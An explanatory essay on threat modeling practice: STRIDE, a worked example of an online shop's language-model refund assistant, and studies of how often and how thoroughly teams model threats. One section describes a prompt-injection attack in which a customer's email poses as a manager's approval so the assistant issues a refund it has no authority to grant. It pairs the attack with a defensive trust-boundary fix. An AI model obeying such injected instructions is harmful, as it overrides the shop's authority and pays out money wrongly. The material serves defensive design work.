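# Why engineers skip threat modeling and what that predicts for AI hazard analysis

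## How threat modeling works and how hazard analysis differs

Threat modeling means using a description of a system to work out what an attacker could do to it and what to do about that. The description can be a whiteboard sketch of a system that hasn't been built yet. Making changes at that stage takes less work, because changing a sketch is much easier than rewriting code that other software already depends on. Microsoft builds threat modeling into its development process. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) notes that the software security nonprofit OWASP and the US standards agency NIST also include it in their guidance.

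Hazard analysis comes from safety engineering, which tries to prevent accidents such as plane crashes and chemical leaks. It is a structured search for the states of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not anyone intends the harm. Like threat modeling, it starts with a description of a system and produces a list of concerns and a list of changes. But a system can still do a great deal of damage after every concern raised in threat modeling has been addressed.

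### Terms and the four questions

The terms used in threat modeling are easy to confuse. Much of the vocabulary goes back to *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a short paper that two Microsoft employees wrote for their colleagues. The paper defines a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. A vulnerability is the characteristic of the system that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit it. If a program sends passwords over a network unencrypted, the threat is that an eavesdropper learns a password and logs in with it, and the vulnerability is the missing encryption. A mitigation is anything the team does to make the threat impossible, harder to carry out or less damaging, such as encrypting the password in this example.

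Formally, then, a threat can be an accident. NIST's glossary entry *threat* is just as broad and covers "any circumstance or event" that could do harm through an information system, such as through unauthorized access or the destruction of data. In practice, security teams mostly use "threat" to mean something an attacker could do. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006), for example, tells designers to consider how an intruder might attack the system.

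Adam Shostack, who ran threat modeling for Microsoft's development process and now trains other companies in it, organizes the work around four questions. The first is "What are we working on?" In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains that he avoids "What are we building?" because that wording invites a team to re-examine everything it has already finished.

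Teams usually draw a data flow diagram, which shows a system as outside parties (people and systems beyond the team's control), processes (running code), data stores (anything that holds data at rest, such as a file or a database), and the flows of data between them. Security people add dotted lines for trust boundaries. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) defines these as places where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. For example, a trust boundary separates a web server from a stranger's browser. Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram, and give the example of trusting a dentist with your teeth but not with your spark plugs.

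The next question is "What can go wrong?", which lists of threats such as STRIDE help answer. "What are we going to do about it?" has four standard answers: reduce the risk, eliminate it, accept it, or transfer it to someone else. Shostack does not ask how the team will fix the problem, because sometimes the team should drop the feature or live with the risk.

The last question is "Did we do a good job?" At first it was a mechanical check that the team had a diagram and had found some threats. Later it also covered whether the people involved would do threat modeling again. Fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, softened the wording to a "good enough job" in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, with beginners in mind. Shostack has reservations about the change because "good enough" is hard to define.

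### Where STRIDE came from

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg published it in an internal Microsoft journal on April 1, 1999, and outsiders could not read the paper for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*. Kohnfelder and Garg wanted every product team to consider all six threats while designing its product. In January 2002, Bill Gates emailed all employees announcing the Trustworthy Computing security initiative. One early result was the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security tasks that runs from training staff to responding to flaws found after release. The University of Wisconsin textbook chapter *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025) places threat modeling in the design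 stage. By 2008, Shostack writes, the lifecycle covered all Microsoft products with significant security or privacy risks and required threat models of "all new features and the product as a whole".

Each of the six threats violates a security property. The pairings below come from Hernan and colleagues, and the examples concern an online shop that uses a language model to run its support inbox.

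| Threat | Property it breaks | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger writes in under a customer's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters an order record so that an old purchase looks recent |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer asks for a refund, later denies having asked, and no record settles it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A reply contains another customer's home address |
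| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of junk email keeps real customers from getting an answer |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A customer gets a refund approved that only staff may approve |

### The refund assistant, element by element

The shop's assistant reads customer email, looks up orders and issues refunds. As a data flow diagram it has ten elements. The one outside party is the customer. There are two processes: the assistant, meaning the language model together with the code that hands it each email and the shop's refund policy, and the refund service, an ordinary program that sends money back. The one data store is the order database. Six flows connect them:

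1. the customer's email to the assistant
2. the assistant's reply to the customer
3. the assistant's query to the order database
4. the order record that comes back
5. the assistant's instruction to the refund service to pay
6. the refund service's entry in the order database, recording the payment

A dotted line separates the customer from everything else, and flows 1 and 2 cross it.

This drawing is simplified. It leaves out the payment company and the shop's checkout, which writes the orders. The orders therefore appear without a source, which Hernan and colleagues warn against. A real team would add both missing parts, and would probably argue about whether the model and the code around it are one process or two.

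Once the diagram is drawn, the team has to turn its ten shapes into a list of threats. Microsoft's teams first tried brainstorming. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* (2007), the engineer Larry Osterman recalls big meetings where people went through the pieces of the diagram, asking what the spoofing or tampering threat was against each one. He judges the results too ad hoc. Two of his colleagues, Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, analyzed records of security flaws, and their unpublished analysis became the basis of a more orderly method. Among the threats Microsoft cared about, certain kinds tended to occur on certain kinds of element. Osterman explains why some threats don't apply to some elements. A data store doesn't run at any privilege level, so nobody can elevate their privileges through it. A person can be impersonated and can lie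 about what she did, but "denial of service against a customer" does not mean much.

The result is a table that a team can apply without much security training. Microsoft calls the procedure STRIDE per element. The last two columns show it applied to the refund assistant.

| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E | Number in the drawing | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | X | | X | | | | 1 | 2 |
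| Process | X | X | X | X | X | X | 2 | 12 |
| Data store | | X | | X | X | | 1 | 3 |
| Data flow | | X | | X | X | | 6 | 18 |
| Total | | | | | | | 10 | 35 |

So the standard table gives the team 35 questions to answer, starting with "Could someone pose as the customer?" Osterman's version adds a 36th because he also marks repudiation for data stores. His main concern is logs, which an attacker may flood or erase to hide what he did. The extra question is fair here because the order database records refunds and so is partly a log.

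Shostack says a typical diagram at Microsoft has between 10 and 150 elements. With the same mix of shapes as the ten-element diagram here, a diagram of 150 would produce 525 questions. Many will be dull, and Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* concedes that a team may not care about every threat the table raises. But it is hard to know in advance which ones to skip. Denial of service against flow 6, the refund service's bookkeeping entry, lets a customer claim an unrecorded refund a second time, even though it looks like the least interesting question on the list.

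The table also gives only the category of threat. Someone still has to think of the actual attack, and experienced people miss some. Hernan and colleagues analyze a system that collects sales figures from a company's sales staff, and they discuss tampering with the incoming data at some length. They notice one simple attack only after turning to a prepared list of leading questions. A salesperson could submit the same valid figures twice to win a trip to Hawaii.

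### Two threats followed to a mitigation

The first example is spoofing of the customer. Anyone can put someone else's address in the sender line of an email, and Kohnfelder and Garg listed forged email under spoofing in 1999. An attacker who knows that someone has just bought a laptop from the shop could write in that person's name, say the laptop arrived broken and ask for a refund to a different card. The assistant is vulnerable because it takes the sender line as proof of identity.

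Shostack reports that Microsoft's training put redesign first among the possible responses, followed by standard defenses, defenses of the team's own invention (with caution), and finally accepting the risk. Here, the refund service could be redesigned to pay only the card that bought the item, so the forger would earn nothing. He might still get order details by asking for the reply to be sent to another address, or have a refund issued that the real customer never wanted. The standard defense is to restore authentication, the property that spoofing breaks, by making customers sign in to the shop's website and confirm the request before the assistant touches the order.

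The second threat is elevation of privilege against the assistant. A customer may ask for a refund, but only the shop may grant one. A customer could write a paragraph in an email that looks like an internal note, claiming that a manager has approved a full refund on the order and telling the assistant to process it at once. The language model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one stretch of text, and it does not always distinguish which it should obey. If it follows the fake note, the customer has used the shop's authority to grant their own refund. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

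Not trusting the assistant is a sturdier fix than adding an instruction to ignore such notes. The instruction would be a defense the team invented itself, and it would rely on the same model that the attacker has just fooled. Instead, the team draws a second trust boundary between the assistant and the refund service, and has the service itself check for every payment that the order exists, belongs to the signed-in customer, is still within the return period, and has not already been refunded. A person has to approve payments above a certain amount. The Wisconsin chapter describes the same repair in conventional software, where a team discovers that it checks some input outside the server's trust boundary and moves the check inside.

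With this fix, the refund service has to read the order database as well as write to it, which adds at least one flow to the diagram and three questions for the team to answer. Under Microsoft's procedure, the team updates the diagram and repeats the process.

### Harm without an attacker

Suppose the shop accepts returns for 60 days, but an employee updating the assistant's instructions types 30. The assistant then politely refuses every claim made between day 31 and day 60, citing the policy. This affects far more customers than a single clerk misremembering the rule would, and thousands of people may lose money the shop owes them before anyone connects the complaints.

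Applying the 35 questions to this episode turns up no threats. The customers were who they said they were, nobody altered a message or an order, the records are complete, no private data leaked, the service never went down, and the assistant had full authority to refuse. The new checks in the refund service don't help either, because they stop bad refunds from going out and a refused claim never reaches them. The closest item on the list is tampering with the assistant, which would lead the team to ask who can change its instructions. The team would answer that only authorized staff can, and authorized staff made the change in this episode.

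STRIDE misses this failure even though it covers accidents as well as malice. Kohnfelder and Garg's examples include files that a user deletes inadvertently and data that a divide-by-zero error corrupts. But the accidents on their list damage the system's data or service, or give someone access they shouldn't have. Here the data are correct and the service is running, but the rule is wrong. Engineers use STRIDE to check whether six security properties hold, and a system can have all six and still do the wrong thing to the people it was meant to act on. The Wisconsin chapter, from a textbook co-written by one of STRIDE's inventors, makes the same point with a medical device. A configuration error makes the device malfunction and endanger the patient, and none of the STRIDE categories covers that. The chapter half-seriously proposes STRIDED, with a final D for "damage" or "danger".

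Examining the diagram one element at a time also makes the refund assistant's fault harder to find. Each part works as its builders intended, but what the whole system does doesn't match what the shop promised its customers, and no single element shows that mismatch. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge a related limit within security. They cannot show that components which are each immune to a threat stay immune when combined.

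Hazard analysis, unlike threat modeling, starts with losses. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, define a loss as losing anything of value that a stakeholder would find unacceptable to lose, such as human life or customer satisfaction. A hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the system's environment. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E, which the systems engineering handbook SEBoK quotes in *System Safety*, limits hazards to conditions that could lead to death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. The broader definition is more useful for software that handles money and decisions about people, because a wrongly refused refund fits the military list poorly, if at all.

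For the shop, the loss is that customers do not get money they are owed. One hazard that leads to this loss is that *the refund system decides claims on terms other than those the shop has promised*. This hazard mentions neither the language model nor the employee's typing, because Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to describe a state of the whole system "regardless of the cause". An analyst who names one cause at this point will tend to overlook the others. The next step is to invert the hazard into the constraint that the refund system must decide every claim on the promised terms. Leveson and Thomas also suggest a constraint for when prevention fails. Here, it might be that the shop must notice wrong decisions within a day and be able to find and repay everyone affected.

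The analyst waits until this point to look for ways the constraint could break. The employee could mistype the number. The shop could change its policy for new orders while the assistant applies the change to old ones as well. The model could count the 60 days from purchase instead of from delivery, as it should under the policy. An intruder could also edit the instructions, so hazard analysis includes attackers, but it finds them by starting from the harm they might cause. According to *What is STPA?* (Leveson, 2013), all hazard analysis techniques aim to find the scenarios that lead to hazards, and so to losses, in order to eliminate or control them. The techniques differ in how they search. FMEA, for instance, lists the ways each part can fail, while STPA looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some context.

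Security measures can themselves cause problems. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Renters drove the cars onto ferries and switched off their engines. When the ferries moved, the device disabled the cars, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device had worked as its designers intended. The refund assistant now has a similar but smaller problem, because the sign-in step that keeps out forgers will also keep out a customer who has lost access to her account.

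A threat modeling team could still catch the wrong return period. "What can go wrong?" is an open question, and Shostack says he phrased it that way to widen the range of answers. Somebody might well say, "We could give it the wrong policy." But the finding depends on who is in the room, since nothing in the STRIDE table prompts that answer.

### The other meaning of "threat model"

AI developers also use "threat model" to mean a scenario in which a model contributes to severe harm, such as a novice using a chatbot to make a pathogen. They may use the scenario to decide which dangerous abilities to test for. Shostack noted in 2008 that security people used the phrase in more than one way, sometimes for what a system has to withstand ("what's your threat model?") and sometimes for the written analysis of a design. The AI usage is closer to the first. Developers don't need a data flow diagram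 to describe such a scenario, and the model is the source of the danger, whereas in security the system is usually under attack.

The term is also still used in its security sense. The International AI Safety Report 2026 recommends threat modeling "to identify vulnerabilities" (quoted by the policy institute IISD in *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*). Because the term has both meanings, a company can truthfully say it has threat models for its language model even if nobody has examined how a forged email could affect the refund assistant that runs on it.

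## What counts as skipping, and how common it is

The complaint that engineers skip threat modeling can mean any of four things. The first is that the team never considers threats. At the shop with the refund assistant, such a team would connect the language model to the inbox and the refund service, check that refunds arrive, and launch. The second is that the team considers threats ad hoc, as they come to mind. A developer might remember that sender lines are easy to forge and add a sign-in step, but she follows no procedure and keeps no record for the whole system, so it is a matter of luck whether anyone also thinks of the fake note from a manager.

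A more careful team works through all 35 questions before launch but never opens the diagram again. Six months later, the assistant can also change delivery addresses, and nobody has asked who might misuse that. A team can also do the analysis but ignore the result. It finds the fake-note attack, writes it down, and launches without the extra checks in the refund service. A team accepts a risk when someone with the authority to do so looks at the threat and decides to live with it. If the threat sits on a list and nobody decides, the team has ignored it, even though the product looks the same from the outside either way.

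Different kinds of skipping need different remedies. A course on common attacks might help a team that never thinks about them, but it would do little for a team that has a list of threats and nobody assigned to fix them.

A company can also do all of these at once, in different products. OWASP SAMM, a questionnaire for grading a company's security work, allows for this. One item covers whether the company reviews how its designs handle identified threats, and the possible answers are no, yes for some applications, yes for at least half, and yes for most or all.

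### Hard cases

Real developers' accounts are harder to sort. For *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical, and also very hard*, Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who write or maintain open-source software. Some never set time aside to look for threats but keep an attacker in mind while they code. One described a "constant background thought" that somebody could attack the code they were writing, and would then stop to work out how.

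This is ad hoc threat modeling. The developer does ask what can go wrong, and may be good at answering, but considers only the code on the screen, and colleagues have no way to check the reasoning. A few interviewees also worried that outside contributors would not be "paranoid" enough to think the same way.

Another developer did not actively look for threats and called the process "mostly common sense". Common sense may be enough in some fields. Several interviewees write cryptographic libraries, where the threats are well known and someone who has learned them can go through them quickly. A language model that pays refunds is a newer kind of system, so a developer will know fewer of the ways to attack it.

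Other interviewees start from the defenses. They pick a secure framework, follow the usual best practices, and in a few cases never check whether any threat calls for them. Kaur and colleagues class this as ad hoc practice too, but it seems more accurate to say that these developers never considered threats. They haven't analyzed their own system, even if whoever wrote the best practices had particular threats in mind. Their software may still be quite safe against common attacks. At the shop, encrypted connections and up-to-date libraries would stop many intruders, but they would not stop the customer who types a fake approval, because that attack depends on how this system connects email to refunds.

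Whether threat modeling counts as skipped sometimes depends on whether we are judging a person or a project. At one large company-backed project, the security team does structured threat modeling with outside auditors and condenses the result into a checklist that every developer uses when reviewing code. The developers don't need to know the threat model behind the checklist, so Kaur and colleagues count their work as ad hoc. But the project does have a structured analysis, and the security team often revises the checklist when someone reports a vulnerability.

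A few interviewees had started their project by copying (forking) someone else's and had inherited a threat model along with the code. One of them reviewed it and added threats. Another assumed the earlier analysis was sound. If the copied code has since changed, that project now has an outdated analysis that its own developers never did.

### Why open-source developers work ad hoc

The interviewees had 12.9 years of open-source experience on average, and each had worked on at least one project where security matters, such as a password manager or a web browser. The interviewers avoided the phrase "threat modeling" at the start and asked how people look for "threats/vulnerabilities/security issues", so that someone who had never heard the term could still describe what they did.

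Almost all of them (22 to 24 of the 25, on the paper's scale) worked ad hoc. One used STRIDE and one used attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attacker's goal down into the steps that would achieve it. Both went back to their analysis when they changed security-related code. One more had used LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart to STRIDE, on a project that never reached working code. A majority drew their systems, so the lack of a diagram can't be the whole explanation. About half recorded threats mainly in an issue tracker, the list of bugs and tasks that most projects keep anyway. This takes almost no extra work, but the separate entries don't show the system as a whole.

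Many of the reasons arise because open-source contributors are mostly volunteers with little time. One contributor advised others not to bother with "STRIDE and whatnot". Project owners also feared dampening enthusiasm. One developer said threat modeling didn't sound like much fun when there were "other more fun things to build", and another expected a formal process to meet "quite a lot of pushback". Some projects begin as hobbies, and their developers see no point in securing something that nobody uses yet.

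Teams can be too scattered or too small for threat modeling to seem practical. Scattered teams struggle to get everyone to a whiteboard. One interviewee remembered a contributor who worked hard on his own to list threats and mitigations, and then the team disappeared. Very small teams doubted that a formal method was worth it. A password manager developer had used structured threat modeling on teams of hundreds at financial companies, but thought this project was "just too small". The STRIDE user, who worked alone, found it boring and recommended doing it with other people.

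Interviewees also cited a lack of expertise, since nobody outside the company-backed projects had security specialists to call on. One pointed out that structured methods require background knowledge that they don't supply. Another had seen people "fool themselves into thinking they're secure" because they had ticked every box. Others objected to the paperwork, which goes out of date as the code changes. About half thought that what they already did was good enough.

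Kaur and colleagues reply that structured methods can be much lighter than these developers believe. For example, a team can apply STRIDE to only a few components. The attack-tree user had dropped most of the recommended documentation and doubted whether the result was "completely" threat modeling. Other interviewees had drawn their system, found threats and chosen mitigations, but didn't think this was threat modeling because they hadn't followed a named method. Kaur and colleagues compare this to functional fixedness, a term from psychology for seeing an object only in its usual use.

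The reply is convincing about time but, as the paper concedes, works less well for scattered teams. For a quick start, Shostack advises teams not to write down what everyone already knows. That is fine for people who share an office, but not for strangers in different time zones who have never discussed the design. A method can also be too light. A developer who recalls the six STRIDE words while coding has better prompts than before but still has no procedure and no record, which is close to what most of the interviewees were already doing.

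The researchers also could not show that the ad hoc projects were less secure. They used an automated tool to count vulnerabilities in 32 of the interviewees' projects. The three with more structured processes had 0, 2 and 95. Most of the ad hoc projects had none or one, though some had more than 30. The projects differ so much in size and purpose that these counts are weak evidence either way.

### What the prevalence figures count

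The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is the longest-running count of security practices in companies. Assessors from the security company Black Duck interview firms about more than 120 activities and record which ones each firm carries out. For the sixteenth edition, Black Duck (2026) assessed 111 organizations in sectors such as finance, healthcare and technology, and used the same list of activities as in the fifteenth. The scorecard in Black Duck's datasheet *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)* covers the 121 firms in the fifteenth edition. The descriptions in the table paraphrase Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023).

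| Activity | What the firm does | Firms out of 121 |
|---|---|---|
| Security feature review | Checks that an application has the security features it needs and that they work | 99 (82%) |
| Design review for high-risk applications | Has experienced reviewers try to break the design | 56 (46%) |
| Architecture analysis using a defined process | Follows a set procedure that people outside the security team can carry out, and documents flaws and business risk | 37 (31%) |
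| Feeding results into standard designs | Changes its standard designs so that other teams don't repeat the mistake | 8 (7%) |

The table puts threat modeling at 82 percent or 31 percent, depending on the row. Readers will probably quote the 82 percent, because Black Duck says the activity in the top row is usually called threat modeling. But a reviewer can do that activity by checking the login, access rules and encryption without following any particular method. The 31 percent is closer to the rate of structured threat modeling, because Black Duck excludes ad hoc approaches from that row and gives Microsoft's method as an example of what counts. That row's criteria are also strict, so a team that runs through STRIDE for every new feature but never writes down the business risk might not meet them.

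Interview results are similar. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025) compared what 26 practitioners said in interviews with the statement that threat modeling is widely used in practice. Seventeen agreed with it and eight disagreed. But much of the threat modeling the 17 described was lightweight, and only five participants, all in regulated fields such as cars and medicine, mentioned formal methods. Participants whose customers did not take security seriously were less likely to do threat modeling.

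Vendor surveys are weaker evidence. Security Compass sells software for threat modeling, so it benefits if companies believe that their competitors are doing it and that doing it by hand is a struggle. Its report *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025) uses a consultancy's survey of 130 people, mostly in the United States, at companies with at least 500 developers. Among the companies that do threat modeling, 45 percent do it for every release, and the rest do it once a year or only before a product's first release. A third of the companies cover more than three quarters of their applications. These are among the few figures on how often teams repeat an analysis, but the sample is small.

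Some caution is in order because Security Compass may have mixed up two survey questions in an earlier edition. The summary of *The 2023 State of Threat Modeling* (2023) states that just 10 percent of respondents believe they cover at least 90 percent of their applications, but in the charts those numbers belong to a question about the share of high-risk vulnerabilities that threat modeling prevents.

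At the other end of the scale, *Development of a threat modelling framework and a web-based threat modelling tool* (Getir, 2024), a master's dissertation, surveyed owners and managers of businesses with fewer than ten employees. Of the 320 people contacted, 21 replied and 19 met the size criteria. None of the 19 had ever done threat modeling. They mostly blamed a lack of knowledge and time, and four thought cyber threats didn't apply to them. But the survey was open to businesses of any kind, and one that doesn't write software, such as a restaurant, is in a different position from a software team that has never done threat modeling.

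*Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues, 2021) is the only one of these studies that had ordinary programmers write code. The researchers paid 138 people with programming experience, recruited through the research platform Prolific, £5 each to write code that stores a password. When asked afterwards, 77 of them (55 percent) said they had considered threats to a stored password. The threats they named were mostly sensible, such as someone stealing the database.

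Their code looks less reassuring, since only 53 of the 138 hashed the password, which means scrambling it so that a thief can't just read it, and only two met the researchers' standard for best practice. When the researchers asked people why they had written their code the way they did, only 18 mentioned a threat they were trying to stop. The 55 percent may also be too high, because asking about threats can prompt people to think of them. One participant, who had stored the password as plain text, replied that they hadn't considered threats in the code but assumed there were some, "like brute hacking".

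Hallett and colleagues also cite a survey by Weir and colleagues, in which 22 to 30 percent of Android developers used security assurance techniques. Those techniques include code review as well as threat assessment, so the figure doesn't isolate threat modeling either.

### Why none of this adds up to a rate

The figures have different denominators. Black Duck counts firms, Security Compass counts companies, with one employee reporting each company's habits, and Hallett and colleagues count individuals doing a single small task. The 111 organizations in the latest BSIMM have about 91,200 applications between them, or roughly 820 each, and a firm's entry on the scorecard does not show how many of its applications anyone reviewed. An individual's practice can also vary between projects. All 25 of the open-source developers had looked for threats in at least one project, but more than half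 also had a project where they hadn't looked at all.

Self-reports can be wrong in either direction. Some of the open-source developers would have answered "no" to a question about threat modeling even though they did most of the steps, and some of the password programmers answered "yes" to a question about threats but stored the password in plain text.

The hardest problem is that the sample leaves out developers who never consider threats. After five trial interviews, Kaur and colleagues added screening questions, because people who neither looked for threats nor knew how to had nothing to tell them. From then on, participants had to look for threats at least "sometimes" or be familiar with an established method. This screening is reasonable for a study of how people do threat modeling. The researchers also sought out projects where security matters. They make no claim about how common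 threat modeling is in open source generally, and they expect their results to be an upper bound.

Most of the other samples also favor people and organizations already interested in security. Security Compass selected respondents who rated themselves competent in secure coding standards, and the Dutch interviews were with people already promoting threat modeling. Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) describes the participating organizations as having "successful" security programs. *Exploring the Shift*, an academic study of 211 organizations in the BSIMM data, notes that they include some of the world's largest and most security-focused companies. Hallett and colleagues did not select for an interest in security, and 61 of their 138 programmers did not report considering threats. But their study used a £5 exercise with no real users, which is a poor guide to what the same people do at work.

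The figures mostly err toward overstating how common structured threat modeling is, so they still support a conclusion about it. About two thirds of the firms on the BSIMM scorecard had no defined process that met Black Duck's test, and these firms care enough about software security to have outsiders assess it. The strict test lowers the share of firms that qualify somewhat, but counting a whole firm when only some of its teams have such a process raises it. Unless companies that never sign up for such an assessment are more diligent than those that do, structured threat modeling is a minority practice. It is still unknown how many teams never consider threats at all, and none of these surveys measures how often a team finds a threat and then ignores it.

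## Time, diagrams and the missing stopping point

Many of the open-source developers who worked ad hoc said they had no time for anything more thorough, but interviews don't show where the time would go. Cruzes, Jaatun and colleagues (2018) could observe this because they introduced STRIDE to five teams at one company and sat in on the sessions. Their paper, *Challenges and Experiences with Applying Microsoft Threat Modeling in Agile Development Projects*, lists 21 challenges. Seventeen arose while the teams were still making lists, drawing diagrams or holding meetings, and the other four concern the results.

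The company has fewer than 100 employees in Norway, Poland and Finland, and makes software for fleet management, travel information and ticketing. Its agile teams build software in short cycles and let the design develop as they go. None had done threat modeling before. Each team listed its assets, the things worth protecting, and ranked them by value and by how easily someone could exploit them. It then drew a data flow diagram and met to look for threats. The researchers observed eight sessions, typically one to two hours long, and one researcher talked with the teams' security champions every other week for six months.

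One of the researchers also ran the meetings, because the company had little security expertise. The researchers acknowledge that they may have caused some of the difficulties, and a company's first attempts can't show how much effort threat modeling takes for a practiced team. But these teams had an outside expert to lead their sessions, which most teams lack.

### Ten hours on a diagram

Some teams spent more than ten hours on the diagram before asking any STRIDE questions. The security champion usually drew it but needed details from colleagues who knew other parts of the system. Some champions found the job overwhelming, and teams felt that it took time from "development activities" and left them with fewer features to show.

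Much of the difficulty was deciding how much detail to draw. When a diagram was too coarse, the discussion became vague, and the researchers sometimes had to draw a more detailed one during the meeting. Diagrams that were too detailed took many meetings to get through. The same choice arises with the refund assistant. Drawing the language model and the code around it as two processes instead of one, with a flow in each direction between them, adds 12 questions. But a diagram with a single process doesn't show where the fake manager's note reaches the model.

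Even a careful diagram may be wrong. The teams told the researchers that they didn't know how their systems really worked, particularly where there was a lot of old code, so they drew how they believed the systems worked. They also had no plan for keeping the diagrams current. They generally expected to do this once now and perhaps again in a year. The researchers couldn't tell them how often would be enough.

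Larger organizations have similar trouble. *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023) gives an earlier and longer account of the Dutch interviews, which covered 13 people at seven organizations. One interviewee said the documentation that teams supply is "almost never up-to-date". Big systems often had no overall description, even among the architects, and inviting three architects to a session risked an unfocused discussion.

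Some of this time would be needed even without threat modeling, though, because a team has other reasons to know what its system consists of. The Dutch interviewees valued the sessions partly because they made people find out. One described starting from a rough outline and waiting for somebody to shout that there was another part, which colleagues on the same team had never heard of.

### 166 questions

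The number of questions depends on the diagram's size. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system that turns customers' emails into market reports. Applying the standard STRIDE table to that system produces 166 questions.

| Element | Number | Questions for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 10 | 6 | 60 |
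| Data store | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Data flow | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| Outside party | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All elements | 46 | | 166 |

At five minutes each, the questions take 830 minutes, or almost 14 hours. That is seven two-hour sessions, and two hours is about as long as the Dutch interviewees thought a session should last. With six people in the room it comes to 83 hours of work, not counting the drawing.

Five minutes per question is an assumption. At two minutes the total drops to about five and a half hours, and at ten it rises to nearly 28. Some questions need very little time, such as Microsoft's example of spoofing against a service that treats all callers alike. But a team could easily spend an hour on what a hostile email might make a language model do. *AegisShield* (2025) puts manual STRIDE work on complex systems at several hours or even days. That range is only a rough check, because the paper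 takes it from earlier publications and presents a tool meant to replace the manual work.

The standard table already saves time. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) calls it time-consuming to ask about all six threats for every element, and doing so for this system would take 276 questions and 23 hours.

The Norwegian researchers stopped after two or three sessions with each team because they couldn't run the meetings indefinitely. At five minutes a question, three two-hour sessions would get through 72 of the 166 questions, or 43 percent. Unsurprisingly, the sessions covered much less of the diagrams than the researchers had expected, and team members were frustrated. Nearly half of the questions in the table are about data flows, which may help explain another complaint, that STRIDE kept the discussion on communication channels and away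 from the rest of the product. But the researchers had also chosen to apply STRIDE at the interfaces, which would have the same effect.

In the standard table, each new flow adds three questions, whether the diagram already has six flows or sixty. One Dutch interviewee said that the time needed "increases exponentially" as an application gets more flows in and out, but that is not literally true for this table. The market-report system has 4.6 times as many elements as the refund assistant and 4.7 times as many questions. Doubling its flows would raise the total from 166 questions to 247. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a different method, lists "threat explosion" among STRIDE's well-documented weaknesses, but that is also steady growth from a high starting point.

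The remark fits combinations of threats better. Suppose a stranger sends the fake manager's note from a forged customer address. Each trick has its own question in the table, but none covers using both together. With 166 threats there are 13,695 possible pairs and 748,660 groups of three. Each added threat doubles the total number of combinations of all sizes, so that total grows exponentially.

The interviewee may not have meant the combinations, since no team works through them one by one. Bigger systems also involve more teams, who have to find a time when everyone is free and then agree on the diagram. That could make the work feel exponential even though the list of questions doesn't grow that fast.

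### Short development cycles

Fourteen hours would be easier to accept if a team had to spend them only once. Threat modeling developed alongside sequential development, in which a team finishes its design before coding and so has something stable to analyze. Agile teams never reach that point. They often work in two-week cycles called sprints, and 14 hours is about a sixth of each person's working time in a sprint. The teams in Norway, Poland and Finland thought that even a one- or two-hour meeting took up a lot of a sprint.

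Repeating only part of the analysis is a compromise that saves time but can miss threats. Theurich, Witt and Richter (2023), who reviewed 35 papers for *Practices and challenges of threat modelling in agile environments*, point out that discussing the whole diagram in every cycle takes too long, while discussing only the changes risks missing a dependency that changed as well. Suppose the refund assistant gains the ability to change delivery addresses. A team that looks only at the new feature will ask whether a stranger could redirect someone's parcel, which the sign-in step mostly prevents. It may not notice that a signed-in customer could redirect her own parcel and then claim a refund because nothing arrived at the old address. This fraud depends on the combination of the new feature and the old refund rule, each of which is reasonable on its own.

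Theurich and colleagues report that Kus and Sohr proposed repeating the analysis when the business process, trust boundaries, interfaces or assets change, instead of on a fixed schedule. This takes little effort, and the new delivery feature would trigger a new analysis. An update to the language model might not, because it changes nothing on the diagram, though it may change which fake notes the assistant obeys.

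Even a short analysis competes with a team's other work. Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025), in *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, interviewed 19 people at 12 German companies about security in general. High costs came up seven times, extra workload six times and conflicts over priorities five times. One manager remarked that customers never dare to say they don't need security, but features tend to take priority.

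*Threat Modeling in Modern Software Development*, a book chapter on experiences with agile organizations, says bluntly that "agile" is no excuse, because security resources are always limited and threat modeling lets a team deal with the most important areas first. This is a fair answer to a team that does nothing, but a team needs some idea of what is important before it can decide which of the 166 questions to ask. In the 2018 study, the asset meetings served roughly that purpose, and motivation was higher in them than in the STRIDE sessions that followed.

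### Whether practice brings the cost down

The Norwegian group later combined four studies in *Adopting threat modelling in agile software development projects* (Bernsmed, Cruzes and colleagues, 2021). One draws on observations and documents from five teams in a single organization and is probably the 2018 study again. The others are interviews with eight people at four organizations, a survey of 45 students at two universities, and interviews with seven teams in one organization. The paper again finds that agile teams find threat modeling challenging. Sion and colleagues say that the challenges it reports correspond to what they heard in the Netherlands. This agreement is useful because the Dutch interviewees were describing their own programs, which no researcher had set up for them.

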